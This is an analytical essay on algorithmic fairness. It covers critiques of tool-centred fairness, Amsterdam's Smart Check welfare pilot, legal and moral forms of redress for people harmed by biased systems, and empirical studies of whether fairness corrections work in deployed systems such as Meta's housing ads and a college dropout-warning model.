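Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, think that both the corrections and the tests are wrongly confined to the tool itself. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to leave out what surrounds it. This makes software reusable, but fairness and justice belong to institutions such as courts and employers, so applying these concepts to the tool alone is, in their words, a "category error".

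Their main example is a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Its maker might guarantee that certain thresholds will keep the racial gap below a stated figure. But judges decide who is released, and they follow such scores inconsistently. If a judge departs from the score more often for one kind of defendant, the guarantee may be worthless, even though the tool works as promised.

They also doubt that a formula can capture what people mean by fairness. An employer may lawfully dismiss a worker for one reason but not another, even though the outcome is the same. Which errors matter also depends on the setting. A résumé screen that wrongly lets someone through leads to an unnecessary interview, while a wrong "high risk" label can keep a person in jail. A tool built for one court may not suit another. They name five such traps, the last of which, as summarized in *The Fairness Field Guide*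 (2022), is failing to see that the best solution may not involve technology.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan spent half a decade co-writing a textbook on fairness in machine learning, and describes the work as an exercise in disillusionment. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) judges that the movement for fair algorithms has done very little to prevent harm. He asks the reader to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they might commit, based on a score those people could hardly challenge, and the lack of a gap would not settle whether that was just.

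Hiring software is his clearest example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers check whether its machine-learning product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave much higher scores to the same recording when they added a bookshelf behind the candidate. Even if such a tool treats every race and sex alike, he argues, it demeans the applicants who must perform for it, most of whom are seeking low-paid work. No fairness measure captures this harm, because each is applied to one system at a time. He thinks employers use these tools to avoid admitting that they don't know how to choose staff, so he calls making the tools fair "a bandage for a bandage".

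Narayanan lists a few cases in which companies or governments acted on a discriminatory algorithm. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased by gender, and a British police force changed a tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits public scrutiny and the threat of legal action. In other cases, he finds three obstacles that better statistics will not remove. Some institutions are broken, whatever software they use. Others give people no means of appeal, as when welfare agencies accuse claimants of fraud on the basis of flawed data. The third obstacle is political disagreement. When Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016, Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live at an eligible address. He thinks democratic politics, rather than scholars of fairness, should settle how much of that gap a delivery company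 ought to close.

He would rather have researchers study what he calls algorithmic bureaucracies, meaning the whole organisation that makes the decision, including its staff. Stevenson's study of Kentucky, which he cites, illustrates why, because it found a racial gap that an engineer could not have found by inspecting the risk score. After the state introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. Within any one county the two groups gained about equally, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban ones.

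His essay interprets well-known cases and does not measure how often corrections succeed. Solid evidence is scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that researchers still know little about how deployed public systems behave inside their organisations. Someone can also accept that fairness depends on the whole institution and still want to repair the faulty part, just as mechanics fix brakes even though road safety also depends on drivers and roads.

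Narayanan does not fully agree with those who favour prevention either. He worries less about bias audits, impact assessments and consultation during a system's design than about the lack of explanations and appeals once it is running. A model that passed every test before launch would not satisfy him. But his argument supports asking, before anyone builds a model, whether the organisation should be making this kind of decision at all.

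### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that many fairness measures invite levelling down, because developers can satisfy them by making the system worse for the group it served better.

Suppose a cancer screening system detects 90 of every 100 cancers in one group and 70 of every 100 in another. A developer can equalise the rates by making the system miss 20 more of every 100 cancers in the first group, but this doesn't improve the health of anyone in the second.

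By their account, many current measures reach equality by making every group worse off. Hardly anyone would defend that, but many people would defend a correction that helps the worse-served group by making the better-served group worse off. When an organisation has a fixed number of places to give out, such as appointments with a specialist nurse, one group can hardly gain unless another loses. The number of correct diagnoses is not fixed, so the objection to making a group worse off is much stronger there.

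Egalitarians have a standard reply to the levelling-down objection. Most of them value other things besides equality, so they can say that the equalised screening system is better in one respect but much worse overall, and that no sensible egalitarian would choose it. This answers the objection to egalitarianism, but it does not defend a developer who enforces an equality constraint and checks nothing else. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. A hospital might require the system to detect at least 85% of cancers in every group. Meeting that minimum would require improving the service for the second group and would give no reason to harm the first.

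The hospital could meet that minimum after deployment by lowering the threshold for the second group, but it would then recall more healthy people for tests. So levelling down is an objection to pursuing parity, whether before or after deployment. It is a reason to act early only because better data can raise one group's detection rate without extra false alarms, and hospitals need time to collect such data.

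### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do what advocates of prevention recommend. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, and by the city's figures more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer and better-chosen investigations, with no bias against vulnerable groups. It later gave journalists access to its code and results. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the journalists' analysis.

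The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and past benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins such as postal codes. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the model.

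The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that represents welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop some features, and Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits its members with "valuable input". In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end, but the city went ahead with it. The council had written that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that scoring every applicant was disproportionate and affected applicants' fundamental rights.

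A false positive here is an applicant whom the model flags without good reason. The city decided that the share of applicants wrongly flagged should be the same in every group. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. But among the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch had given no cause for investigation, so by this measure the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

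Unusually, the city put its caseworkers through the same test. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. It gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals among past applicants whose cases had merited investigation, and did the reverse among the rest. After retraining, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags. The team had not tried to correct any other gap, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and other applicants had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results by nationality would not guarantee equal results for, say, migrant women. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city wrote that the model treated people more equally than current practice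 on almost all sensitive characteristics, and chose cases better than its staff did.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model flagged more applicants for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating.

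Lighthouse Reports can explain part of this. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population, so the threshold was probably too low. The city could easily have raised it. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. This is the measurement problem again, because the model learned what past investigators had thought worth pursuing. Nobody has a good explanation for why the bias changed direction.

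Chance may explain part of the gap. Ferrara warns that single-number measures of bias often pick up noise when groups are small. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 120 of the men and, at a rate 22% higher, about 146 of the women. A gap that large would appear roughly one time in 13 even if the model treated men and women alike. The real group sizes and rates may have been different, but the city could not have been very certain from a pilot of this size whether the model was biased.

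The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the team wanted perhaps 12 more months to refine the model. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council he would have struggled to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

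De Zwart takes the result as proof that the idea was wrong from the start, since the city had used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend. This is hard to dispute as a judgment on preventing bias through design. The city chose features carefully, held consultations, tested for bias and reweighted the training data, but the model did not stay fair for even one summer of new applications. The reweighting had fitted the model to applicants from a year or more earlier.

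But prevention can also mean refusing to rely on a system until it has worked on real cases, and in that sense it succeeded in Amsterdam. Rotterdam's model stayed in use until journalists exposed it, whereas Amsterdam looked for bias in its own pilot, found it and stopped after nearly 1,600 applications. Amsterdam's first trial had no consequences for anyone. A second such trial, using the reweighted model and new applications, would probably have revealed the reversal before the model sent anyone to the investigators.

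Stopping the pilot did not make the screening fair either. Applications went back to the caseworkers, and the city had already measured the caseworkers' bias against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that going back to them was also a decision to use a biased process. According to the Pulitzer Center account, the city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions and has postponed it several times.

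## The case that redress is owed to people, whatever happens to the model

Stopping Smart Check protected later applicants from the model, but it couldn't undo the investigations the pilot had already triggered. Likewise, a new target for the health program would help future patients, but patients passed over because of the old scores have already gone without the extra care. People who hold the third position think the organisation owes those applicants and patients something, whether its engineers correct, retrain or discard the model.

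Thomsen argues in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* that disadvantaging a group without using group membership is morally bad because of the harm it causes, and that unequal rates are not bad in themselves. On this view, an organisation that closes a gap between groups prevents further harm, but the harm it has already done is as bad as before.

Organisations respond to harm from AI with public statements far more often than with compensation. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 AI incidents in *What Comes After Harm?* They found public statements by those responsible in 51% of incidents, changes to the system's design in 11% and compensation in 6%. The incidents include deepfakes and car crashes as well as biased decisions, and the researchers used a language model to classify them from summaries and news reports. Private payments seldom make the news, so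 the true compensation rate is probably higher.

### Five forms of reparation

The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005) lists the standard forms of redress in international human rights practice: restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition. The document concerns gross human rights violations and serious breaches of the laws of war, and it creates no new legal duties. A refused loan applicant couldn't rely on it in court, but the list is still useful for checking what an organisation has left undone.

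Restitution puts the victim back in their original situation as far as possible. If a welfare agency stopped a family's benefit because a model wrongly flagged them for fraud, the agency would restore the benefit and delete the flag from their file.

Compensation is money for any damage that someone can put a price on, including lost opportunities and earnings. In 2023 iTutorGroup settled a case for $365,000 after a US regulator accused it of using software that screened out female applicants aged 55 or over and male applicants aged 60 or over. *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (Rana, 2026) reports that the case involved more than 200 qualified applicants, so equal shares would be less than $1,825 each.

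Rehabilitation means medical and psychological care, along with legal and social services. A hospital whose program overlooked very ill patients could treat the conditions that worsened in the meantime.

Satisfaction covers disclosing the truth, apologising publicly and issuing official statements that restore a person's reputation. A city that accused people of fraud because of a faulty score could publish how the score worked, tell each of them that the accusation was false, and apologise.

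Guarantees of non-repetition are meant to stop the same harm from happening again. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes a 2018 case in which a Finnish tribunal found that a lender had refused credit based on statistics about other people, using criteria such as gender, first language and age. The tribunal prohibited the lender from using that method.

Correcting a model is mostly a form of non-repetition, although it also counts towards satisfaction if it ends a continuing violation. An organisation that only corrects its model has therefore provided no restitution, compensation or rehabilitation.

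### What the person lost

To compensate someone, an organisation has to compare what happened to them with what would have happened under a fair system. For a rejected job applicant, this means asking whether a fair system would have hired them, a counterfactual outcome that nobody can observe.

In 1994 a Hamburg company advertised for an "experienced female assistant" and never answered Nils Draehmpaehl's application. The European Court of Justice's *Nils Draehmpaehl v Urania Immobilienservice OHG* (1997) distinguishes between applicants who would have got the job if the selection had been fair and those who would have lost to a better candidate anyway. The second group lost only fair consideration of their applications, and a country may cap their compensation at three months' pay. The employer must prove that an applicant would have failed anyway, because the employer holds all the applications.

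With an automated system, an auditor can at least rerun old cases. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes replacing each applicant's protected attributes, and close stand-ins for them, with those of the favoured group, then rescoring the application. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the auditor counts the applicant as harmed. Reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% for a review guided by group membership. But Barach tested the method on public census and court data, not real job applications, and defined "harmed" by the same rescoring. The method also misses any stand-in the auditor hasn't listed. And because it scores people one at a time, it could "accept" 300 applicants for 50 vacancies.

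The answer also depends on which fair system the auditor uses for comparison. In the earlier lending example, the lender reached equalized odds by refusing more people in group A, without changing its decisions for group B. The 150 creditworthy people it refused in group B lost nothing compared with that corrected model, but 100 of them lost a loan compared with a model that approved 90% of creditworthy people in both groups.

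Losses can also compound. Someone who misses a promotion loses the pay rise and may also miss the next promotion, because only people in the higher rank can apply for it. After Chicago held back a group of firefighters in 1986, a jury had to estimate their chances of reaching later ranks. It gave one man no chance of becoming a captain, although he had become one in 1999. It gave another a 90% chance of becoming a captain and a 100% chance of becoming a battalion chief, a rank open only to captains. The Seventh Circuit (2004), the federal appeals court that reviewed the verdicts, still thought estimating probabilities was the best way to handle such losses.

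Some harms don't reduce anyone's earnings. Amazon's résumé screener marked applicants down for attending a women's college, which is insulting even to an applicant who would have lost to a better candidate. The UN list allows compensation for such "moral damage". But if women hear about such a tool and stop applying, the company has harmed them too, and they have no rejected application to use as evidence. Chatham House notes that individual complaint processes deal better with serious harm to a few people than with harm to many, and recommends allowing group complaints against a whole system. Even if a group complaint succeeds, the women who never applied might receive no compensation.

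### Fifty jobs and 1,000 applicants

Suppose a biased system rejected 1,000 applicants. A fair system would have hired 50 of them, but nobody can tell which 50. If each job was worth $40,000, those 50 people lost $2 million in total.

In an ordinary civil case, a claimant has to show that they would, more likely than not, have got the job without the employer's wrongdoing. Each applicant here has only a 5% chance of being one of the 50, so all 1,000 would lose and the employer would pay nothing. The American judge Easterbrook (2007), in *Baylie v. Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago*, considered a similar example, in which 140 Black workers were not promoted but five of them would have been without discrimination. He noted that a court could instead give each worker 5/140 of the extra income, which lawyers call loss of a chance.

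The employer in the example could either choose 50 applicants at random and pay them for the full loss, or pay each of the 1,000 applicants a twentieth of it.

| | 50 people paid in full | 1,000 people paid a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to each | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Total cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| People paid who lost a job | 2.5 on average | 50 |
| Money reaching people who lost a job | $100,000 on average | $100,000 |
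| Money going to everyone else | $1.9 million on average | $1.9 million |

Either way, the employer pays exactly what its bias cost the applicants, but 95% of the money goes to people who would not have got the job. The lottery fully compensates two or three of the 50 who would have got it and leaves the rest with nothing. Equal shares give all 50 something but leave each of them $38,000 short.

If a fair model would have picked the same 50 people every time, the other 950 never had a chance. The argument that equal shares are fairer because every applicant lost a one-in-20 chance would then fail, since the 5% reflects only that the court doesn't know who the 50 are. Better records would get more of the money to them. If an auditor could show that the 50 were among a particular 200 applicants, each of the 200 would receive $10,000, and a quarter of the money would reach the right people.

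Paying all 1,000 in full would cost $40 million, 20 times the loss. In *Albright v. City of New Orleans* (2002), the Eastern District of Louisiana listed cases in which American courts divided the relief instead. In one, an appeals court overturned an order to promote eight firefighters when only two would have won promotion without the discrimination.

Another American judge, Posner (1996), in *Doll v. Brown*, thought that damages for loss of a chance were particularly suitable for contested promotions, provided that courts also apply the rule to strong claims. Someone who had a 75% chance of promotion should receive 75% of the loss, or employers as a whole will pay for more harm than they caused. In a Boston police case in the federal court for the District of Massachusetts, the two sides agreed to value each officer's lost chance at 36.26% of full back pay.

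### Algorithmic reparation

In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue that this search for individual losses overlooks how inequality works. Courts look for a culprit, a victim and a link between them, but racism and sexism operate through many institutions at once. Davis and colleagues would therefore build redress into the decision systems.

Amazon's engineers tried to make the résumé screener ignore gender, but it kept using proxies for gender. A reparative screener would instead use gender to raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and would adjust further for characteristics such as race and age. In criminal justice, *Algorithmic Reparation* suggests that Black defendants might need a higher score before a court treats them as high risk, to allow for heavier policing. In a later essay, also titled *Algorithmic reparation*, Davis describes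 technical changes as one part, often a minor one, of a wider effort led by communities.

The proposal does little for the individuals a system has already harmed. A woman whom Amazon's tool marked down in 2015 gains nothing if the company raises another woman's score ten years later. *Redress and worldmaking* (Zhang, 2023) notes that whether this still counts as reparation depends on a definition that philosophers dispute. The proposal may also disadvantage an applicant who has never discriminated against anyone.

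American law may also forbid it. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) warned that courts would probably regard many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", because courts had ruled against fixed numerical weights for race in university admissions, whatever their purpose. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions has strengthened that warning. *Race-Aware Algorithms* replies that taking race into account is not always discrimination, and that the existing systems were never neutral measures of merit. This is a good defence of using race to check a model for errors, but a weaker defence of giving one group a fixed bonus.

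*Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) suggests that an institution able to influence how people behave might reach equal representation of men and women while treating both fairly. To do so, it would have to know the long-term effects of its policies.

Public opinion is another obstacle. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,193 people. Participants of all kinds liked systems that ignored demographic groups and disliked those that favoured privileged ones, but they disagreed about systems that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as neutral systems, while conservatives rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. In bail decisions, opinion divided by race instead. Telling participants about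 past injustice did not change their views, perhaps because they disagreed about who was marginalised.

### Uses whose harms cannot be undone

*Algorithmic Reparation* concludes that employers should not use machine learning to hire people at all if they can't make the software reparative. It also warns that there is often no technical way to undo what an automated system has done. Some people go further and would bar any use whose harms are irreversible, arguing that an organisation has no right to risk a harm that redress can't make up for. A lender can repay most of the cost of a wrongly refused loan, but nobody can give back two years in jail or cure an illness that became untreatable while a program ranked the patient too low.

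The usual reply is that people also do lasting harm and leave fewer records of how they did it. In *Doll v. Brown*, a veterans' hospital refused to consider Charles Doll, an electrician who had recovered from throat cancer, for a foreman's job. The government never called the person who made the appointment to testify, and Judge Posner could not be certain who would have won a fair contest. If the hospital had used a scoring model, it could have kept every input and score.

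But records are of little use to people who can't see them. Rana points out that rejected applicants often don't know which variables a system used or why it rejected them, because the organisation holds the evidence. Chatham House describes teachers in Houston who risked losing their jobs over scores that came from a private company's algorithm and that they couldn't check. In 2017 a federal court refused to throw out their claim, and the school district later settled and abandoned the system.

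The case for a ban is strongest where nobody needs to make the decision. Police don't need to scan every face in a crowd, for instance, but a court has to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Without a model, a judge who may be just as biased will decide alone. A ban in court would make sense only if judges did less irreversible harm without the model than with it.

### The facts in dispute

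Evidence can't settle whether a lender owes money to someone it refused in good faith. But the three positions also disagree about matters of fact:

- Do output corrections close gaps in systems that organisations are already using, and do the gaps stay closed?
- Can engineers correct a language model after training, when it may have no single score or threshold to adjust?
- Do the effects of past decisions fade once an organisation corrects its system, or do they persist through credit files, job histories and new training data? The faster they fade, the less redress remains to be done.
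- Can anyone identify the people a system harmed, and can those people prove their case?
- Do compensation programmes reach most victims within a few years and restore what they lost? If they don't, prevention matters more, and so may bans.
- Can regulators make an organisation correct or delete a biased system, and how often do they do so?

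## Do output corrections work in systems already in use?

Cruz and Hardt tested output corrections on public data. In a working system, a vendor may control the model, and people keep applying while engineers adjust it. Outsiders have rarely been able to test a correction under those conditions.

### Meta's housing advertisements

The closest thing to a field test comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta's system predicts which users will click on an advertisement and shows it mainly to them, so the audience can be heavily skewed towards one race or sex even when the advertiser wanted a mixed one. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to bring the audience of each housing advertisement closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Meta's correction checks the audience while a campaign runs, then raises or lowers the bids for particular users to shift the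 mix.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the first independent test. They bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products and services such as golf, hair products and university courses, and labelled one in each pair as housing so that Meta would correct its delivery. Eighteen of the pairs tested for racial imbalance. In all 18, more than 10% of the uncorrected advertisement's views would have had to move between racial groups to match the target mix. With the correction, the figure was below 10% in all 18 pairs and below 5% in 15.

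By that measure the correction works. But Meta doesn't publish the target mix, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the results of the corrected advertisements. Those results are bound to be close to their own average, so the test would not reveal a correction that always missed the true target in the same direction.

On average, corrected advertisements also reached 9.82% fewer people and cost the advertiser 12.02% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw it less, which is called levelling down. Much of this seems to come from how Meta designed the correction. When the researchers split the same budget equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women, in nearly every comparison each group saw more of the advertisements than under Meta's correction.

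The settlement's measure is also easy to satisfy in unhelpful ways. It counts views rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfect balance. It also lets Meta miss the 10% racial target on 19% of larger housing advertisements. In a sample of political advertisements, the biggest 19% received 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues say that Meta could exempt its biggest campaigns, but not that it does.

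Meta has voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit advertisements, where no settlement sets a target. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for the uncorrected hair-product advertisement, 55–60% when it carried a job or credit label, and 43–44% when it carried the housing label. This was only one advertisement shown to three audiences, but it suggests that much of the correction's effect on housing advertisements came from the binding target.

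### One method on eight datasets

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the free software library Fairlearn that sets thresholds for each group, much as Hardt and colleagues proposed. The eight evaluations used public data on criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and school grades, with two or three types of model for each. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of "yes" predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after applying the tool with demographic parity as the goal.

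| Gap before correction | Model and dataset pairs | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The five failures in the top row are measurement problems. Four come from COMPAS and census data, which include some very small groups. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one always has a rate of 0% or 100%, so a single prediction can set the whole gap. Narla repeated the measurement without groups of fewer than 30 people, and all four failures became successes. One COMPAS model's gap grew from 0.545 to 0.714 with all groups included, but shrank from 0.385 to 0.187 with only the larger groups.

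The fifth failure involved a model of school grades. The tool had chosen its thresholds using the same records that trained the model. The model had nearly memorised those records, so its scores for those pupils were a poor guide to its scores for new ones, and the gap widened from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose the thresholds on records the model hadn't seen, the gap fell to 0.007, but the same change made the correction less effective for the other types of model Narla checked.

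The count also includes one dataset, the law school records, twice. It supplied two of the eight evaluations and five of the nine successes in the top row. Counting it once leaves 6 successes out of 11 or 7 out of 12, depending on which version is kept. Leaving out tiny groups as well gives 10 of 11 or 11 of 12. So the correction nearly always narrowed the gap where it was large and the groups were big enough to measure.

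Narla warns against correcting models that are already nearly fair, but the evidence that this does harm is weak. In the worst case, measured bias rose from 0.009 to 0.031, still far below the 0.1 that researchers often treat as acceptable. In another, it rose from 0.018 to 0.019. Two of the three cases compared types of business, such as partnerships and corporations, rather than groups of people.

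Decisions can also get worse even as the gap between groups narrows. In the consumer loan data, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction made the rates almost equal by raising the share of predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in all four groups, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Narla had also set the tool to give equal weight to accuracy on defaulters and on people who repaid, but did not test that change separately, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the fairness rule.

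### Six corrections for a college's warning system

Narla could choose the data and build the models. Colleges that buy software to predict which new students will drop out often can do neither, because the vendor controls the model and supplies only scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six corrections that a college could still make without looking inside the model or retraining it. They built a stand-in for the vendor's model and used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, keeping 42,138 of them for the final test.

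"Positive" here means that the model predicts a student will succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student who isn't on any adviser's list, so nobody contacts them. A false negative is a student who would have finished anyway but takes up an adviser's time.

Before any correction, the model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic ones. Part of that gap reflected a real difference in outcomes, since the paper's error rates imply that about 84% of the international students and 66% of the domestic students in the test data completed their programmes on time. But the model also missed a larger share of struggling international students than of struggling domestic ones. The table shows the results of using each method to correct for residency.

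| Correction | Predictions changed | Predicted to succeed, domestic | Predicted to succeed, international | Struggling students missed, domestic | Struggling students missed, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.6% | 91.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| GetFair | 942 | 79.4% | 91.6% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 0 | 75.6% | 91.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option | 1,141 | 71.3% | 92.1% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
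| Bias scores | 76 | 75.6% | 91.2% | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Bias mitigation | 706 | 75.6% | 95.6% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Group-balanced thresholds | 15,485 | 47.0% | 43.6% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

GetFair looks for one better threshold for everyone. It brought the two groups' predictions closer together by removing domestic students from the advisers' lists, including some who were struggling. Decoupled classifiers refit the scores separately for each group. They changed no predictions when the groups were defined by residency or gender, and 23 when they were defined by age.

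The reject option changes close decisions, here those with scores between 40% and 60%, to favour the group labelled as disadvantaged. The researchers' version applied that label to the smallest group. This was international students, whom the model already favoured, so the correction widened the gap between them and domestic students.

The bias-score method flips individual predictions until the gap between groups falls below a chosen limit. For residency, the method could meet a limit of five percentage points only by predicting that every student would fail, so the researchers relaxed the limit to ten. For gender, it met the five-point limit by predicting success for almost everyone. The model then missed 83.7% of struggling women, up from 56.1%, and 73.4% of struggling men, up from 40.6%. A college administrator who checked only how often the model recognised successful men and women would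 have seen the gap close, which McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre".

The method listed as bias mitigation estimates whether a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and corrects the cases where it would. This method, too, favoured the smallest group, international students, who received all 706 changes. The share of struggling international students whom the model missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. The paper's rates imply that about four in five of the 706 did not complete their programmes and so should have had a call from an adviser.

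Group-balanced thresholds are meant to predict success for half of each group. They missed far fewer struggling students than any other method, but only by flagging about half the college's students. At that rate, with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact around 100 students in the first weeks of term. The researchers consider flag rates of about 8–25% realistic.

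### Methods, choices and vendors

Some of these failures follow from the methods. One threshold can't equalise groups whose success rates differ widely. You can satisfy a rule that compares only successful students by predicting success for nearly everybody, unless you also limit the number of struggling students missed. Some methods are also hard to use. The researchers dropped a seventh method because it handles only two groups at a time and would have needed months of computing for this college.

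Other failures came from how the researchers set up the methods. They reran the two misdirected corrections, treating the group with the lowest rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. The reject option then narrowed the residency gap from 16.1 points to 8.6, although it missed more struggling domestic students. The bias-mitigation version changed nothing, because its other settings were based on the assumption that the group needing help would be a minority. The unmanageable caseloads came from the choice of 50% as the target rate of predicted success for each group. The uncorrected model predicted success for about 82% of all students, so a target of 82% would have kept the lists about as long as before.

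McConvey and colleagues put much of the blame on vendor control, and argue that a college in this position couldn't detect a misdirected correction. That seems too strong, because they detected one themselves from scores, group labels and outcomes, which a college also has. They also didn't test what someone with full access to the model could have achieved, so the study can't show how much difference the vendor's secrecy makes.

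Vendor control does block deeper repairs. The original bias-mitigation method sends altered records to the model to see how its answers change. The researchers assumed that a vendor would not allow this, so they used a substitute. More importantly, the college can't change what the model predicts. The model counts students as failures whether they failed their courses, transferred, or ran out of money, although these groups need different kinds of help. The health program improved because its manufacturer agreed to a new target. If a college's vendor refuses to change the target, the college can only adjust scores that still predict the old one.

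The study covers one college and simulates its contract with a vendor. The researchers couldn't compare their stand-in model with the one the college used, and they had no data on race or disability. They expect the patterns to recur elsewhere, but not the exact figures.

### Missing group labels

An organisation can't set thresholds by group unless it knows who belongs to which group. The Ontario college had records for only 47% of students on whether they were the first in their family to attend college, so the researchers couldn't check for bias against first-generation students. Meta estimates race from surnames and postal codes. The outside reviewer who checks its compliance sees only totals that Meta supplies and can do little to check whether the estimates are right.

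*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) analyses Hardt and colleagues' method when group labels are wrong with some fixed probability. Suppose a lender approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 70% in group B, each group has the same number of creditworthy applicants, and 20% of the labels in each group are wrong. The recorded approval rates will be 86% and 74%, because each recorded group contains some members of the other. To close that gap, the lender refuses 14% of the recorded A applicants it would have approved. The recorded rate is then 74% for both groups, but the true rates are about 80% for A and 68% for B. An audit using the same labels will not find this 12-point gap. Group B is also slightly worse off than before, because some of its members were listed as A.

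Asking people their race gives better labels, but some will decline, and the lender then holds sensitive data that it must protect and may not be allowed to use in decisions. It could ask only a sample of applicants and use their answers just for audits. That would reveal the remaining gap without giving the lender a label for each new applicant. Multiaccuracy looks for patterns of error in ordinary features, so it doesn't need race labels during correction, but someone still needs them to check whether the racial gap has closed.

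### Small groups

The Ontario data put non-binary students, students who declined to state a gender and students with missing records into one "unknown" category. Only 42 of these students were in the test data, and the published rates imply that 18 succeeded. Three corrections appeared to help this group by raising the share of successful students whom the model correctly predicted would succeed from 66.7% to 72.2%, a change from 12 students to 13. The researchers' margin of error for the 66.7% figure runs from 43% to 88%.

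Requiring at least 30 people per group, as Narla did in the recheck, removes the most extreme results but also excludes everyone in smaller groups. The COMPAS recheck left out only eight of 1,235 defendants, but they included every Asian and Native American defendant in the test data. Merging small groups keeps their members in the count, though it may average together people whom the model treats differently. Pooling several years of records gives more reliable estimates if the population and the model have stayed much the same.

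### Changes after the audit

The people a system is used on often change over time. International enrolment at Ontario's colleges grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019, and in 2024 the Canadian government capped student visas. A threshold fitted to the earlier students may work poorly for later ones.

The longest record of such changes comes from *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1.7 million operations at American veterans' hospitals. The researchers trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, then checked them every three months from 2014 to 2023. Gaps between Black and white patients and between women and men shifted over time. Updating the models to keep them accurate for patients as a whole sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened the gaps. An ordinary update can therefore make an earlier audit's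 findings out of date. The study doesn't show how long a fairness correction lasts, because the tests were retrospective and nobody had applied one.

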